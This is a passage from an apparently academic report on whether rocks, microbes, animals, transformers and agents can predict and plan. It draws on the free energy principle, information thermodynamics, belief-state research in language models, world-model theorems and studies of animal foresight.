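The approximate blankets may well preserve the principle's generality. But if nearly everything of any size has one, having one does very little to distinguish brains from other things. Ramstead and colleagues accept this too, and think the principle is vacuous because it is general.

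### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a property of diagrams that show which variables depend on which. By the usual rule, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the full version of the alarm example, power surges can also set off the alarm, and two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it. John has tinnitus, which sometimes leads him to phone when there has been no alarm. The alarm's Markov blanket therefore consists of the movement, the power surge, the two phone calls and John's tinnitus.

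This blanket depends on which variables the modeller included, so nobody would call it the surface of the alarm. If we left the tinnitus out of the diagram, the blanket would shrink while the alarm stayed the same. Bruineberg and colleagues call such blankets "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning. They reserve "Friston blankets" for supposed real boundaries between a system and its environment, and argue that writers on the free energy principle repeatedly shift from one to the other. A scientist who infers something about a cell *with* a model that contains a blanket has not shown that the cell itself makes inferences *within* that blanket. Showing that would take further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics doesn't supply.

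Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree about the danger but prefer a continuum to a sharp split. A modeller can start with a blanket as just a tool and gradually add the real mechanism, such as the processes by which a cell rebuilds its membrane, until the modeller is making specific claims about a real boundary. Ramstead goes further, arguing that being a physical thing at all means being partly independent of one's surroundings, which is what a blanket describes.

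Seth and colleagues also distinguish being a model from having one. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines has two weights on a spinning shaft. If the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outwards and close the throttle. An observer can treat the governor as a model of the engine's load, but the governor doesn't use a model to work anything out. On many theories of how brains work, a brain that generates predictions and corrects them does have a model. Seth and colleagues think it is reasonable to say that a system has a model if saying so leads to new, testable predictions. The stone doesn't meet this condition, because we can already predict its core temperature from the flow of heat.

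### Mere and adaptive active inference

Some defenders of the principle have themselves tried to distinguish autonomous systems from others it covers. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam can synchronize, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, treat the beam as a Markov blanket between the pendulums. The motion of each pendulum carries information about the other, so under the principle each infers the other's state. They call this "mere active inference" and deny that it makes the pendulums autonomous.

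Adaptive active inference, as they define it, requires a model of how one's own actions would turn out. An animal that can't swim, for example, has to stay away from the edge of a river without first learning what falling in is like. To do this, it has to represent the outcomes of different movements and choose the one with the least expected free energy. If a pendulum could do the same, it would seek out a beam whose slight movements revealed the presence of another pendulum.

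This distinction is sensible, but it depends on whether a system compares possible futures, which is close to planning as defined at the start. It doesn't depend on having a blanket, since the clocks have one too. Kirchhoff and colleagues seem to think that all living things compare possible futures, but their example doesn't show it. In it, creatures that jump into the river drown, and after a few generations the rest keep a safe distance. A reflex to turn back whenever the ground gets wet would keep the descendants alive just as well, without comparing any futures.

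Friston co-wrote both this paper and *On Bayesian Mechanics*. The two papers are consistent if the distinction is one of degree, with some systems' models reaching a little further into the future than others'.

### Levin's continuum

The biologist Michael Levin reaches a similar continuum from experiments on living tissue. When a flatworm is cut in two, the head end normally grows a new tail and the tail end a new head. Researchers in his laboratory briefly disrupted electrical communication between the cells of cut worms, and some pieces grew a head at both ends. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms in plain water, they grew two heads again, although nobody had altered their genes. Levin interprets this to mean that the tissue stores a memory of the shape it should build, and that the experimenters rewrote that memory.

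In a 2020 essay, *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, even if unthinking ones. In another of Levin's examples, experimenters scrambled the organs of a tadpole's face, and the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths and mostly ended up where a frog's should be. Fixed movements would have left the frog's face scrambled, so it helps to suppose that the tissue aims at a certain shape and corrects errors.

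Levin compares minds by how far their goals can extend in space and time. A bacterium deals with the sugar around it over a few minutes, a dog with its neighbourhood over days, and a person may work for the state of the planet after her death. He also asks how an engineer could best change what a system does. The engineer would have to alter a clock's mechanism, but could simply change a thermostat's setting, train a dog, or give a person reasons.

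Critics think this stretches the word "cognition" too far. The philosopher Fred Adams has argued that bacteria and plants process information without having the kind of content that beliefs have. We can also describe the flatworm's memory as an electrical pattern with two stable forms, much like a light switch that stays where we leave it. Levin's best defence is that thinking in terms of goals led his group to change the pattern instead of the genes, and it worked. By Dennett's standard, that is good evidence for a real pattern in the tissue's behaviour. But it is evidence for a very narrow kind of goal, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the tissue could combine its memory with other information, as a person can when she learns that a bridge is closed.

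### Prediction as intelligence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that prediction is intelligence, not just one part of it. His most striking evidence is language models, which developers trained only to predict the next token but which can also translate, write programs and solve problems. Predicting text well can require such abilities. To continue "The train left at 9.40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", a model has to do a sum, and to continue other texts well, it has to keep track of a plot or of what each character knows. Agüera y Arcas extends the idea to all life, arguing that even simple organisms persist by predicting their surroundings and themselves. He bases this partly on experiments in which self-replicating programs arose from random code.

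Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, built in the 1870s, is a counterexample. Its wheels and pulleys added up the effects of the moon and sun to forecast the height of the water in a harbour better than most sailors could, but it had no intelligence. Agüera y Arcas can answer that the machine predicted only one thing, could not learn and did not use its predictions, whereas an intelligent system predicts in order to influence its own future. This is a fair answer, but it means that intelligence is prediction plus learning and use, which is a less surprising claim.

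Critics also question what the success of language models shows. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues regard these models as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, which let people use what others have learned. On their view, the intelligence lies in the people who wrote the training text. This view explains how a model repeats a known fact better than it explains how a model solves a new problem. A critic could also accept that a model is intelligent but deny that it believes anything, because an internal state can help a system predict text without representing how the world is.

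### Panpsychism

Panpsychism seems to attribute mind more widely than any other view. Its modern defenders, such as Philip Goff and Galen Strawson, hold that experience is a basic feature of matter. One of their arguments is that physics describes only what matter does. For example, it describes how an electron repels other electrons, but not what an electron is in itself. The brain is the only piece of matter we know from the inside, and it has experience, so perhaps all matter has some very simple form of experience.

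Panpsychists don't need to claim that belief is widespread. The view that thought is everywhere is called pancognitivism, and hardly anyone defends it today. An electron has no memory for storing evidence and no goals for a belief to serve, and it would still lack both if it had some simple experience. Even panpsychists who think that aboutness derives from experience can say that only a complicated arrangement of experiences can be about rain.

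Simple experiences also don't obviously add up to a thought. In 1890, William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand and however hard each thinks of his word, none of them is aware of the whole sentence. Panpsychists have to explain how the experiences of particles combine into a person's. If they do combine in a brain, it must be because of something about the brain's organisation that a rock lacks.

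### The seven cases

On the most generous reading of the free energy principle, the rock has beliefs, but only in the technical sense that its core temperature represents a probability distribution. For Levin, the rock is at the very bottom of the scale, if it belongs there at all, because it pursues no goals. Agüera y Arcas has no reason to include it, since it doesn't use the information its state carries about the future. A panpsychist may say that the rock's particles have experience but the rock as a whole does not.

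The thermostat ranks slightly higher on Levin's scale because it has a goal, and its owner can change what it does without rebuilding it. The hurricane maintains a steady state, so the free energy principle applies to it unless the exact conditions on Markov blankets exclude it. Ramstead suggests that soft blankets could describe things with shifting boundaries, such as candle flames, and a hurricane is similar. Like the pendulums, though, it would engage in mere active inference.

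On Levin's and Agüera y Arcas's views, the magnetic bacterium has a small mind. Kirchhoff and colleagues would probably call it adaptive because it is alive, although swimming along a magnetic field doesn't involve comparing two directions. All these views except panpsychism, which isn't about thought, place the food-caching bird and the person high on the scale. The bird's goals extend to its next search for food, while a person's can extend beyond her lifetime.

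These views disagree most sharply about language models. Agüera y Arcas considers a language model close to the perfect example of a mind, since its training rewarded prediction. Levin's scale doesn't exclude silicon either, and one can change what a language model does by giving it reasons. The free energy principle applies much less naturally. The chips that run the model persist behind a surface as a stone does, so by the same method we could read their internal temperature as an estimate of the room's temperature, but that estimate has nothing to do with the text. To find a blanket around the model itself, we would have to treat the incoming tokens as its senses and the outgoing tokens as its actions, and then show that it has a steady state of its own to return to.

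## What it takes to predict

A stone left in the sun all day is still warm at dusk, and its warmth carries some information about how warm the air will be an hour later. In the broadest sense, the stone predicts. So does almost anything whose state depends on gradually changing surroundings, because their recent past is a guide to their near future.

### The cost of useless memory

Physicists can put a price on information that has no bearing on what comes next. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a system at a constant temperature that a randomly changing signal pushes about. At each step the signal changes, which does work on the system, and the system then settles into a new state in response. Its memory is the mutual information between its state and the present signal. Its predictive information is the mutual information between that same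 state and the next signal. With both measured in bits, the average work wasted when the signal changes is

W = kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive information)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so that kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion.

This is because the signal changes before the system does. The work goes into the system's energy, but how much we could recover depends on how well we can infer the system's state from the signal. The new signal is usually a poorer guide to that state than the old one. The difference is exactly the information about the present that doesn't carry over to the next moment, which Still and colleagues call "useless nostalgia".

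Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.1 at each step, and a latch with two stable positions copies it. The latch's position always matches the present signal, so its memory is 1 bit. It matches the next signal nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the predictive information is 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits of memory don't help predict the next signal, and because of them the latch wastes at least 0.33 kT of energy per step. A cell gets about sixty times as much energy from one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. The latch's total waste is higher, because it also loses energy when it flips to match the signal.

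Anything with a memory therefore has to be predictive to be as efficient as possible, but this doesn't mean that the latch expects anything. If the signal flipped with probability 0.9 instead, the latch would still carry 0.53 bits of predictive information, although its position would match the next signal only one time in ten. An observer who knew this could guess the opposite value and usually be right. The latch can't use the information, and scrambling it wouldn't harm the latch.

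### When forgetting saves work

Still and colleagues assumed that the system has no effect on the signal. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, dropped this assumption. Their agent receives a symbol from its environment and hands back another on the same physical carrier, for example a particle that can sit in either of two wells. It can extract work by taking in symbols it can predict and handing back symbols that are random relative to its memory, much as a gas does work when it expands from a known half of a box into the whole. The most work it can extract per round, in units of kT ln 2, is on average

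H(A | M) − H(S | M)

where M is the agent's memory, A is the symbol it hands over and S is the symbol it gets in return.

If an agent's actions don't affect its environment, the most efficient agent with a given amount of memory predicts as well as that memory allows. Fiderer and colleagues prove that this isn't always true when actions do affect the environment. In their example, the environment returns 0 if the agent sends 0, and returns 0 or 1 with equal probability if the agent sends 1. To predict the response as well as possible, the agent has to remember its last action. That action is then no longer random relative to its memory, so the agent cannot extract any work on average. An agent that forgets its action, and sends 0 about 71 per cent of the time, extracts 0.27 units of work a round. In this environment, no agent can be both the best predictor and the most efficient, however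 much memory it has.

Such environments may or may not be common. In a second example, Fiderer and colleagues varied how much influence the agent's actions had. With partial influence, the most efficient agents they found kept only some of the information that would have helped them predict. With no influence or complete control, the conflict between efficiency and prediction disappeared. The energies involved are also tiny compared with what an animal uses to move, so this trade-off probably matters more to molecular machines than to whole animals. Still, we can't assume that selection for efficiency always produces better predictors.

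### Four stricter requirements

Even a latch carries predictive information, so a useful definition of prediction must require more than that. One requirement is that the prediction can be wrong and that the error affects the system. A latch responds the same way to likely and unlikely signals. A system that expects something should respond differently to the same event depending on whether it expected it, and should adjust its later predictions after a mistake.

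We can also require the expectation to continue when the input stops. A disconnected latch keeps its last value but doesn't update it to match what the signal would be doing now. A person who taps along to a song can keep tapping through a silence. Experimenters often test for this by leaving out an expected event, since a response at that moment can't be a reaction to the event.

A prediction may also have to reach beyond the next moment, so that the system distinguishes between situations that look the same now and at the next moment but differ later. The most demanding requirement is that the prediction depend on what the system might do. A person can expect rain without considering her own actions, but to choose between two paths she needs to know where each leads.

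A system can meet some of the harder requirements without meeting all the easier ones. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine forecast tides far ahead with no input from the sea, but its wheels did not adjust when a forecast was wrong.

### Microbes that prepare

When a mammal swallows the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium warms up in the mouth and then loses its oxygen supply in the gut. *The cognitive cell* describes how Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues exposed bacteria to changes that mimicked this journey. Heat or low oxygen alone switched on genes for dealing with both, according to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*. The link broke down when bacteria evolved in the laboratory under repeated heat with plenty of oxygen.

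The breakdown is good evidence that chemistry doesn't require the link and that the link brings no benefit where warmth isn't followed by a loss of oxygen. But selection made this change over generations, and no single cell learned it. A bacterium that warms up in a flask switches on genes for a gut it will never reach, and as far as we know nothing in the cell detects the mistake. Losing oxygen also triggers the response to warmth, even though a swallowed bacterium warms up first, so some of the link may be crude shared control rather than anticipation. Domesticated yeast is a clearer case of anticipation, because stresses typical of early fermentation make it resistant to later ones, but not the reverse.

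Anticipation of this kind may be uncommon in bacteria. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* describes a search through 203 pairs of growth conditions for cases where one condition switched on genes needed only in the other. The search found two cases. In the stronger case, growth on amino acids switched on genes needed for growth on gelatin, and the researchers suspected that the bacterium couldn't tell the two foods apart.

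Slime moulds can pick up a rhythm within one lifetime. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) exposed *Physarum*, which crawls as a single giant cell, to three spells of cooler, drier air at regular intervals. It slowed down each time. They then kept conditions favourable, and it often slowed down anyway when the next spell was due. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 35 to 60 per cent of samples, depending on the interval. Only 10 per cent slowed down at three missed spells in a row.

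The likely explanation is simple. The slime mould contains many chemical processes that rise and fall at different speeds. Roughly, those whose rhythm fits the cold spells synchronise and peak together when the next spell is due. BioEd Online reports that the team's calculations with a group of such oscillators reproduced the main findings. The oscillators synchronise with regular pulses, soon lose the rhythm when the pulses stop, and recover it after a single later pulse. The expectation therefore outlasts the input. It also fades, but this is weak evidence that the slime mould corrects it in response to error, because the processes would drift out of step even if nothing contradicted the expectation.

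Mueller and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 21 cells of *Amoeba proteus*, a much smaller and faster organism. Each cell received four exposures to blue light, separated by 60 to 100 seconds of darkness. Blue light slows the flow of fluid inside the cell. When the fifth exposure was due but didn't come, the median speed of the flow fell by about 30 per cent. It did not fall significantly at the next two missed exposures.

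Mueller and colleagues also counted the cells whose slowest flow in each period was more than 20 per cent below their earlier median. They found 19 of 21 at the first missed exposure and 8 at the second. By the same measure, 5 and 8 cells slowed down in two periods before any exposure to light, so the first result stands out clearly, but the second is about what chance would give. However, the experimenters knew which period they were measuring. A delayed after-effect of the last flash is less likely, because cells slowed down about equally often with every interval, but each interval had only four to eight cells.

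### Prediction errors in nervous systems

Nervous systems give much better evidence that a failed prediction changes something. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After the monkeys learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice followed the light, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due.

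Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this in 1997 as a signal of prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. In a simple version of the theory, the expected reward V changes after each trial by

ΔV = α × (r − V)

where r is the reward received and α sets the speed of learning. If V starts at 0, r is 1 and α is 0.2, then V is 0.2 after one drop and about 0.89 after ten. If the juice then fails to come, the error is −0.89 and V falls to 0.71. The same juice therefore has a large effect when it is a surprise and almost none when it isn't, which is the difference the latch lacks.

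Some nervous systems predict the effects of the animal's own actions. Certain African fish sense nearby objects with electric pulses, and each pulse also stimulates the fish's sense organs. Curtis Bell blocked the pulses but left intact the brain's command to produce them, and gave the fish an artificial stimulus after every command. When he stopped giving the stimulus, the command alone produced a response opposite to the one the stimulus had caused. The brain had learned what followed the command and was subtracting it from its sensory input. This prediction concerns an act already under way, so the experiment doesn't show that the fish can work out what would follow from a pulse it might not produce.

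### What a next-symbol predictor keeps track of

Artificial networks are useful for studying prediction beyond the next moment, because researchers can choose exactly what there is to predict. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1. Suppose a predictor starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If it sees 01, the random digit must come next. If it sees 10, the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 with equal probability. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

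If that digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 when the earlier digits were 01, and 1 when they were 10. A predictor that kept only the odds for the next digit couldn't tell these two cases apart. To keep predicting well, it needs a probability for each point in the cycle where the source could be, and it has to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every digit. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. "Belief" is used here in a technical sense, since a belief state needn't guide any action.

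A network that reads one symbol at a time and can use only its present state provably needs this information to predict perfectly. The proof doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they can use earlier symbols directly, so Shai and colleagues tested them by experiment. They trained small transformers on artificial sources, then fitted a linear formula to calculate the belief state from the network's internal activity. For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the formula recovered the same fractal from the activity. It recovered nothing when they shuffled which belief state went with which text.

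Another of their sources produces two random digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the differences in next-digit odds much less well (0.31). So the network kept information about later digits, although it was trained only to predict the next one. But these sources had at most five hidden states, and the experiments didn't show that the networks used the information the formula could extract.

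Later work has partly addressed both problems. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, most of them newly designed. The models' weights stayed fixed, but their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. The researchers could then use a linear formula to read the belief states from the models' internal activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they changed a model's activity to encode a different belief state, its predictions shifted to match. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect.

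These results don't show that language models make full use of belief states. The main model in the study typically predicted no better than a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. A belief state also determines the odds for the next letter, so the intervention could have worked by changing those odds alone. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the extra information affects later predictions. The evidence is weaker for more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on text with a hidden variable that moved between eight states. The network's belief states were noisier than an ideal observer's, and information about how the states follow one another raised R² by only about 0.08 over a comparison network.

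A belief state can also have parts. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simple programs that responded to each other, and could read a separate belief state for each program from the networks almost perfectly. If one program has three possible states and the other six, tracking them separately takes 7 numbers instead of the 17 needed to track every combination. Replacing the belief about one program moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied, although this didn't work for every pair of programs.

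Trained transformers therefore meet most of the stricter requirements, at least in simple settings. Errors shape their weights during training, new symbols update their belief states, and some of the information they keep is about symbols beyond the next one. It is harder to show that their predictions depend on their own actions. In the first stage of training the text is fixed, so the network's predictions cannot change what comes next. When a language model produces text, each token it picks becomes part of the input for later predictions, so those predictions depend on what it has already done, but not on what it might do instead.

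## What it takes to plan

Predicting an action's results is part of planning only if the prediction affects which action the system takes. Animals and machines can act well without such predictions, because evolution or training has favoured actions that tend to work. A squirrel may bury nuts in autumn without predicting that food will be scarce in winter. To show that a system plans, one has to find out how it reached its choice, not just whether the choice was good.

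Dennett sorted creatures by how they come to act well. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed responses, and the ones with bad responses die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things and repeat whatever brought a reward. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test an action on an internal model before taking it. Having a model matters most when mistakes are fatal. A Popperian creature can work out what falling off a cliff would do, whereas a Skinnerian creature would have to survive a fall to learn to avoid the edge.

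### Habits and the devaluation test

A rat may press a lever for food because past rewards have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, or because it expects food and wants it. In ordinary conditions, its behavior would look the same either way.

In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to test whether an animal acts from habit or from what it knows about the outcome. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with no lever present, they let the rats eat pellets and injected them with a drug that made them sick, so they came to dislike the pellets. When the lever came back it delivered nothing, so the rats could learn nothing new about the pellets by pressing it. They still pressed less than rats that had no reason to dislike the pellets. Habit can't explain this, because pressing had never made these rats sick. They must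 have used their knowledge that pressing the lever produced pellets.

Adams then found that the result depended on the length of training. Rats that disliked the pellets pressed less if they had been trained for 100 rewarded presses, but as much as before if they had been trained for 500. So the same animal can be guided by outcomes at one time and by habit at another, without any visible change in its behavior. Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect of long training, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed five times to produce it in people.

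An animal could pass the devaluation test without planning. Suppose a rat's brain stores a number for how often pressing leads to a pellet, say 0.9, and multiplies it by how much the rat wants pellets. If the rat's desire for pellets drops from 1 to −1, the value of pressing drops at once from 0.9 to −0.9, and the rat stops pressing without imagining anything step by step. These stored numbers fail when the route to an outcome changes. If the rat learns that the far end of a corridor now leads somewhere else, its number for the turn into the corridor stays out of date until it walks the route again. Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adjust better to changed rewards than to changed routes, which suggests that even people rely partly on stored predictions.

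### Three conditions for agency

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, define agency much as this report defines planning. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably do whatever has the highest expected utility. In their example, somebody has to get to campus and there is an 80 per cent chance of rain. Walking adds 5 for the exercise, and getting wet subtracts 10. The expected utility of walking is therefore 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. The person doesn't have to do this calculation, or choose correctly every time, but must be able to compare the alternatives.

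Comparing the walk with the bus ride uses the same information twice, once to work out each. This is easy to overlook in a brain or an ordinary computer, because reading a memory leaves it intact. Adlam and colleagues point out that quantum physics doesn't always allow information to be reused this way.

The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a state |0⟩, a state |1⟩, or a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the squared sizes of α and β are the chances of finding 0 or 1 on measurement. Suppose a machine can copy |0⟩ and can copy |1⟩. Quantum dynamics are linear, so what the machine does to a superposition follows from what it does to the parts. Given α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it must produce

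α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two separate copies of the original would be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These match only if α or β is zero, so no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. This result is called the no-cloning theorem. Someone can perfectly copy a state only if they already know a basis that contains it, meaning a set of perfectly distinguishable alternatives such as |0⟩ and |1⟩.

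A purely quantum agent therefore couldn't copy the state of its surroundings into a model, or copy that model for each action it wanted to consider. It could move a state from the environment into memory, but then the thing it wanted to act on would no longer be in the environment. It also couldn't try one action on its model, undo it and try the next, because undoing the operation would erase the result.

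Imperfect copies don't help much. We can measure a copy's quality by the chance that it passes a test for being in the original state. If the best possible machine makes M equally good copies from one original, each copy passes with probability (2M + 1)/(3M). That is 5/6 for two copies and 0.7 for ten, and it falls towards 2/3 as M grows. A state picked at random would pass half the time. Since the agent needs a copy for each option it considers, its model of each option gets worse as it considers more of them.

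Even with an unlimited supply of perfect copies, an agent would still have trouble acting on the results of its tests. In one example, the agent wants a qubit to be 0, and each qubit around the agent has a 75 per cent chance of being found as 0. The agent can leave a qubit alone or flip it, and leaving it alone is clearly better. The agent tests each option on a copy and lets the two results control what happens to a third. But the results are themselves superpositions, so they do not reliably select the better option. The third qubit ends up with only a 62.5 per cent chance of being 0, which is lower than if the agent had left it alone without testing.

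The result applies only to systems that stay fully quantum, without decoherence. In decoherence, large objects, or objects that constantly interact with their surroundings, settle into states from one stable basis (roughly, definite positions). Copying is easy within that basis, and Adlam and colleagues show that their agent can then meet all three conditions perfectly. This holds even on Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, on which everything is quantum at bottom, because the agents in it are products of decoherence. Brains and computer chips decohere, so the result does not affect them, but it does challenge theories that place deliberation in a fully quantum state of the brain. It does little to show how rare planners are, because things that don't plan, such as rocks, also decohere.

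### What a capable agent must contain

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot needs no internal model of the world, because it can always look at the world itself. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent does need such a model if it reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

The proof works by giving an agent a choice. Imagine a robot and a stiff door that opens on some fraction of pushes and then swings shut. The robot must raise one hand and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it raises its left hand and the door opens at most k times, or if it raises its right hand and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it should raise the hand that goes with the likelier result. If the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes, the robot should raise its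 right hand when k is 10 and its left when k is 95, switching when k is about 70. An observer who knows nothing about the door can therefore estimate how often it opens by finding the value of k at which the robot switches hands, and can learn the effects of every other action in the same way.

The theorem needs some assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the state in full, has at least two actions, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal. Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. The agent may fail, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ is the estimate recovered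 from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less. When the true probability P is 0.5, an agent that handles goals of 50 steps with a δ of 0.04 lets us estimate P to within about 0.10. With goals of 1,000 steps, we can estimate P to within 0.07 even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one. For rare events, the error can be large relative to P. When P is 0.001, the estimate from the 50-step agent can be off by as much as 0.0065, more than six times P, so the agent may know nothing about how likely such events are.

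The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can recover nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at getting immediate results. In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank at about the expected rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

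Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that picks a hand by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and we can learn nothing from its choices. Below the limit, the error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, though more slowly than for an agent that doesn't randomise.

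Oddly, the result holds even when the agent can't see the state at all. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can tell them apart. The agent therefore has to know the odds to choose well at the start, and it can reach a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know anything about the world behind its observations.

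### Containing a model and consulting it

Neither theorem shows that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say so explicitly; they prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" now covers everything from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly. An agent that plans uses a model to predict the consequences of actions it might never take, whereas a policy gives it an action for a situation.

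The door example shows that a robot can act optimally without working out what is going to happen. Somebody could write 101 cards, one for each k from 0 to 100, that tell the robot which hand to raise. If the robot read the right card and then pushed the door, it would do as well as possible, and an observer could recover the door's probability from its behaviour. Cifuentes makes a similar observation about the partly observed case, where an optimal agent can move at random after its first choice, so its only "reasoning" comes at the first step.

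Cards can't cover every goal, because the number of possible goals grows faster than exponentially with their length. A complete set would be as impossible as Block's lookup table. That is a good reason to expect a general agent to compute its answers from something compact, but it doesn't show that the computation compares outcomes. Adlam and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that a well-trained network must in effect use a causal model of its environment, which is more than the theorem proves. Richens and colleagues say that an agent can handle new goals without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, though it would need to know this to adapt to changed environments.

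A system can also use a model without planning. Some robot vacuum cleaners keep a map of where they have been and turn away from places they have already cleaned. The map affects what the vacuum does, but the vacuum doesn't compare the results of going left and going right.

The devaluation test suggests how to get better evidence. An experimenter changes what the system represents about an outcome, gives it no chance to learn from acting, and checks whether its choice changes to match. Experimenters usually do this with animals by changing the food or the maze, but in artificial networks they can change the representation itself.

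### Jays, ravens and rats

Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues (2007) gave western scrub-jays a reason to prepare for a particular morning. Over six days, each jay spent some mornings in a room with breakfast and others in a room without it. During this time the jays received only powdered nuts, which they couldn't store. Then one evening they unexpectedly got whole pine nuts, which they could hide in either room. They hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast.

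The jays had never hidden food there before, so reward can't have taught them to do it. But they may have hidden more food in the room because they associated it with hunger. In a second experiment, the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other, and they tended to hide each food in the room where they hadn't been given it. Hunger can't explain that, though a general preference for variety in each place might.

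Ravens seemed to plan even more flexibly. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to use a stone to get food out of a box. They then took the box away and, 15 minutes before bringing it back, offered the ravens a tray that held the stone and several useless objects. The ravens picked the stone about four times in five, and did about as well when they had to wait 17 hours. They also often chose the stone over a small piece of food they could eat at once.

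Johan Lind (2018) showed that an animal that doesn't think about the future could do the same. In his simulations, an object that leads to food gains value of its own. The animal learns by the same kind of prediction-error rule that fits the monkeys' dopamine neurons, except that the learned value of whatever comes next counts as part of the reward. After enough successes, the animal values the stone nearly as much as the food it leads to. A raven that takes whatever it values most on the tray will then choose the stone over useless objects and over a less valuable piece of food. His simulations reproduced the main results for ravens, and for great apes in similar experiments.

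These experiments therefore can't show that ravens have foresight, though they may have it. A better test makes the right tool depend on the upcoming task. Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020) showed New Caledonian crows a particular baited device, offered them five objects five minutes later, and let them use the device ten minutes after that. The crows took the tool that fitted the device they had seen and left others that had been useful before. A fixed value for each tool can't explain that choice, although a learned link between seeing a device and taking a certain tool might.

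Recordings from rats' brains provide evidence about planning. In the 1930s psychologists noticed that rats in a maze often stop at a fork and look one way and then the other, and do so less as a route becomes familiar. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded from cells in the rat hippocampus that normally fire when the animal is in a particular place. While a rat paused at the fork, these cells fired as if it were moving ahead along one branch and then the other. Kenneth Kay and colleagues (2020) found that in moving rats this activity could alternate between two possible paths about eight times a second.

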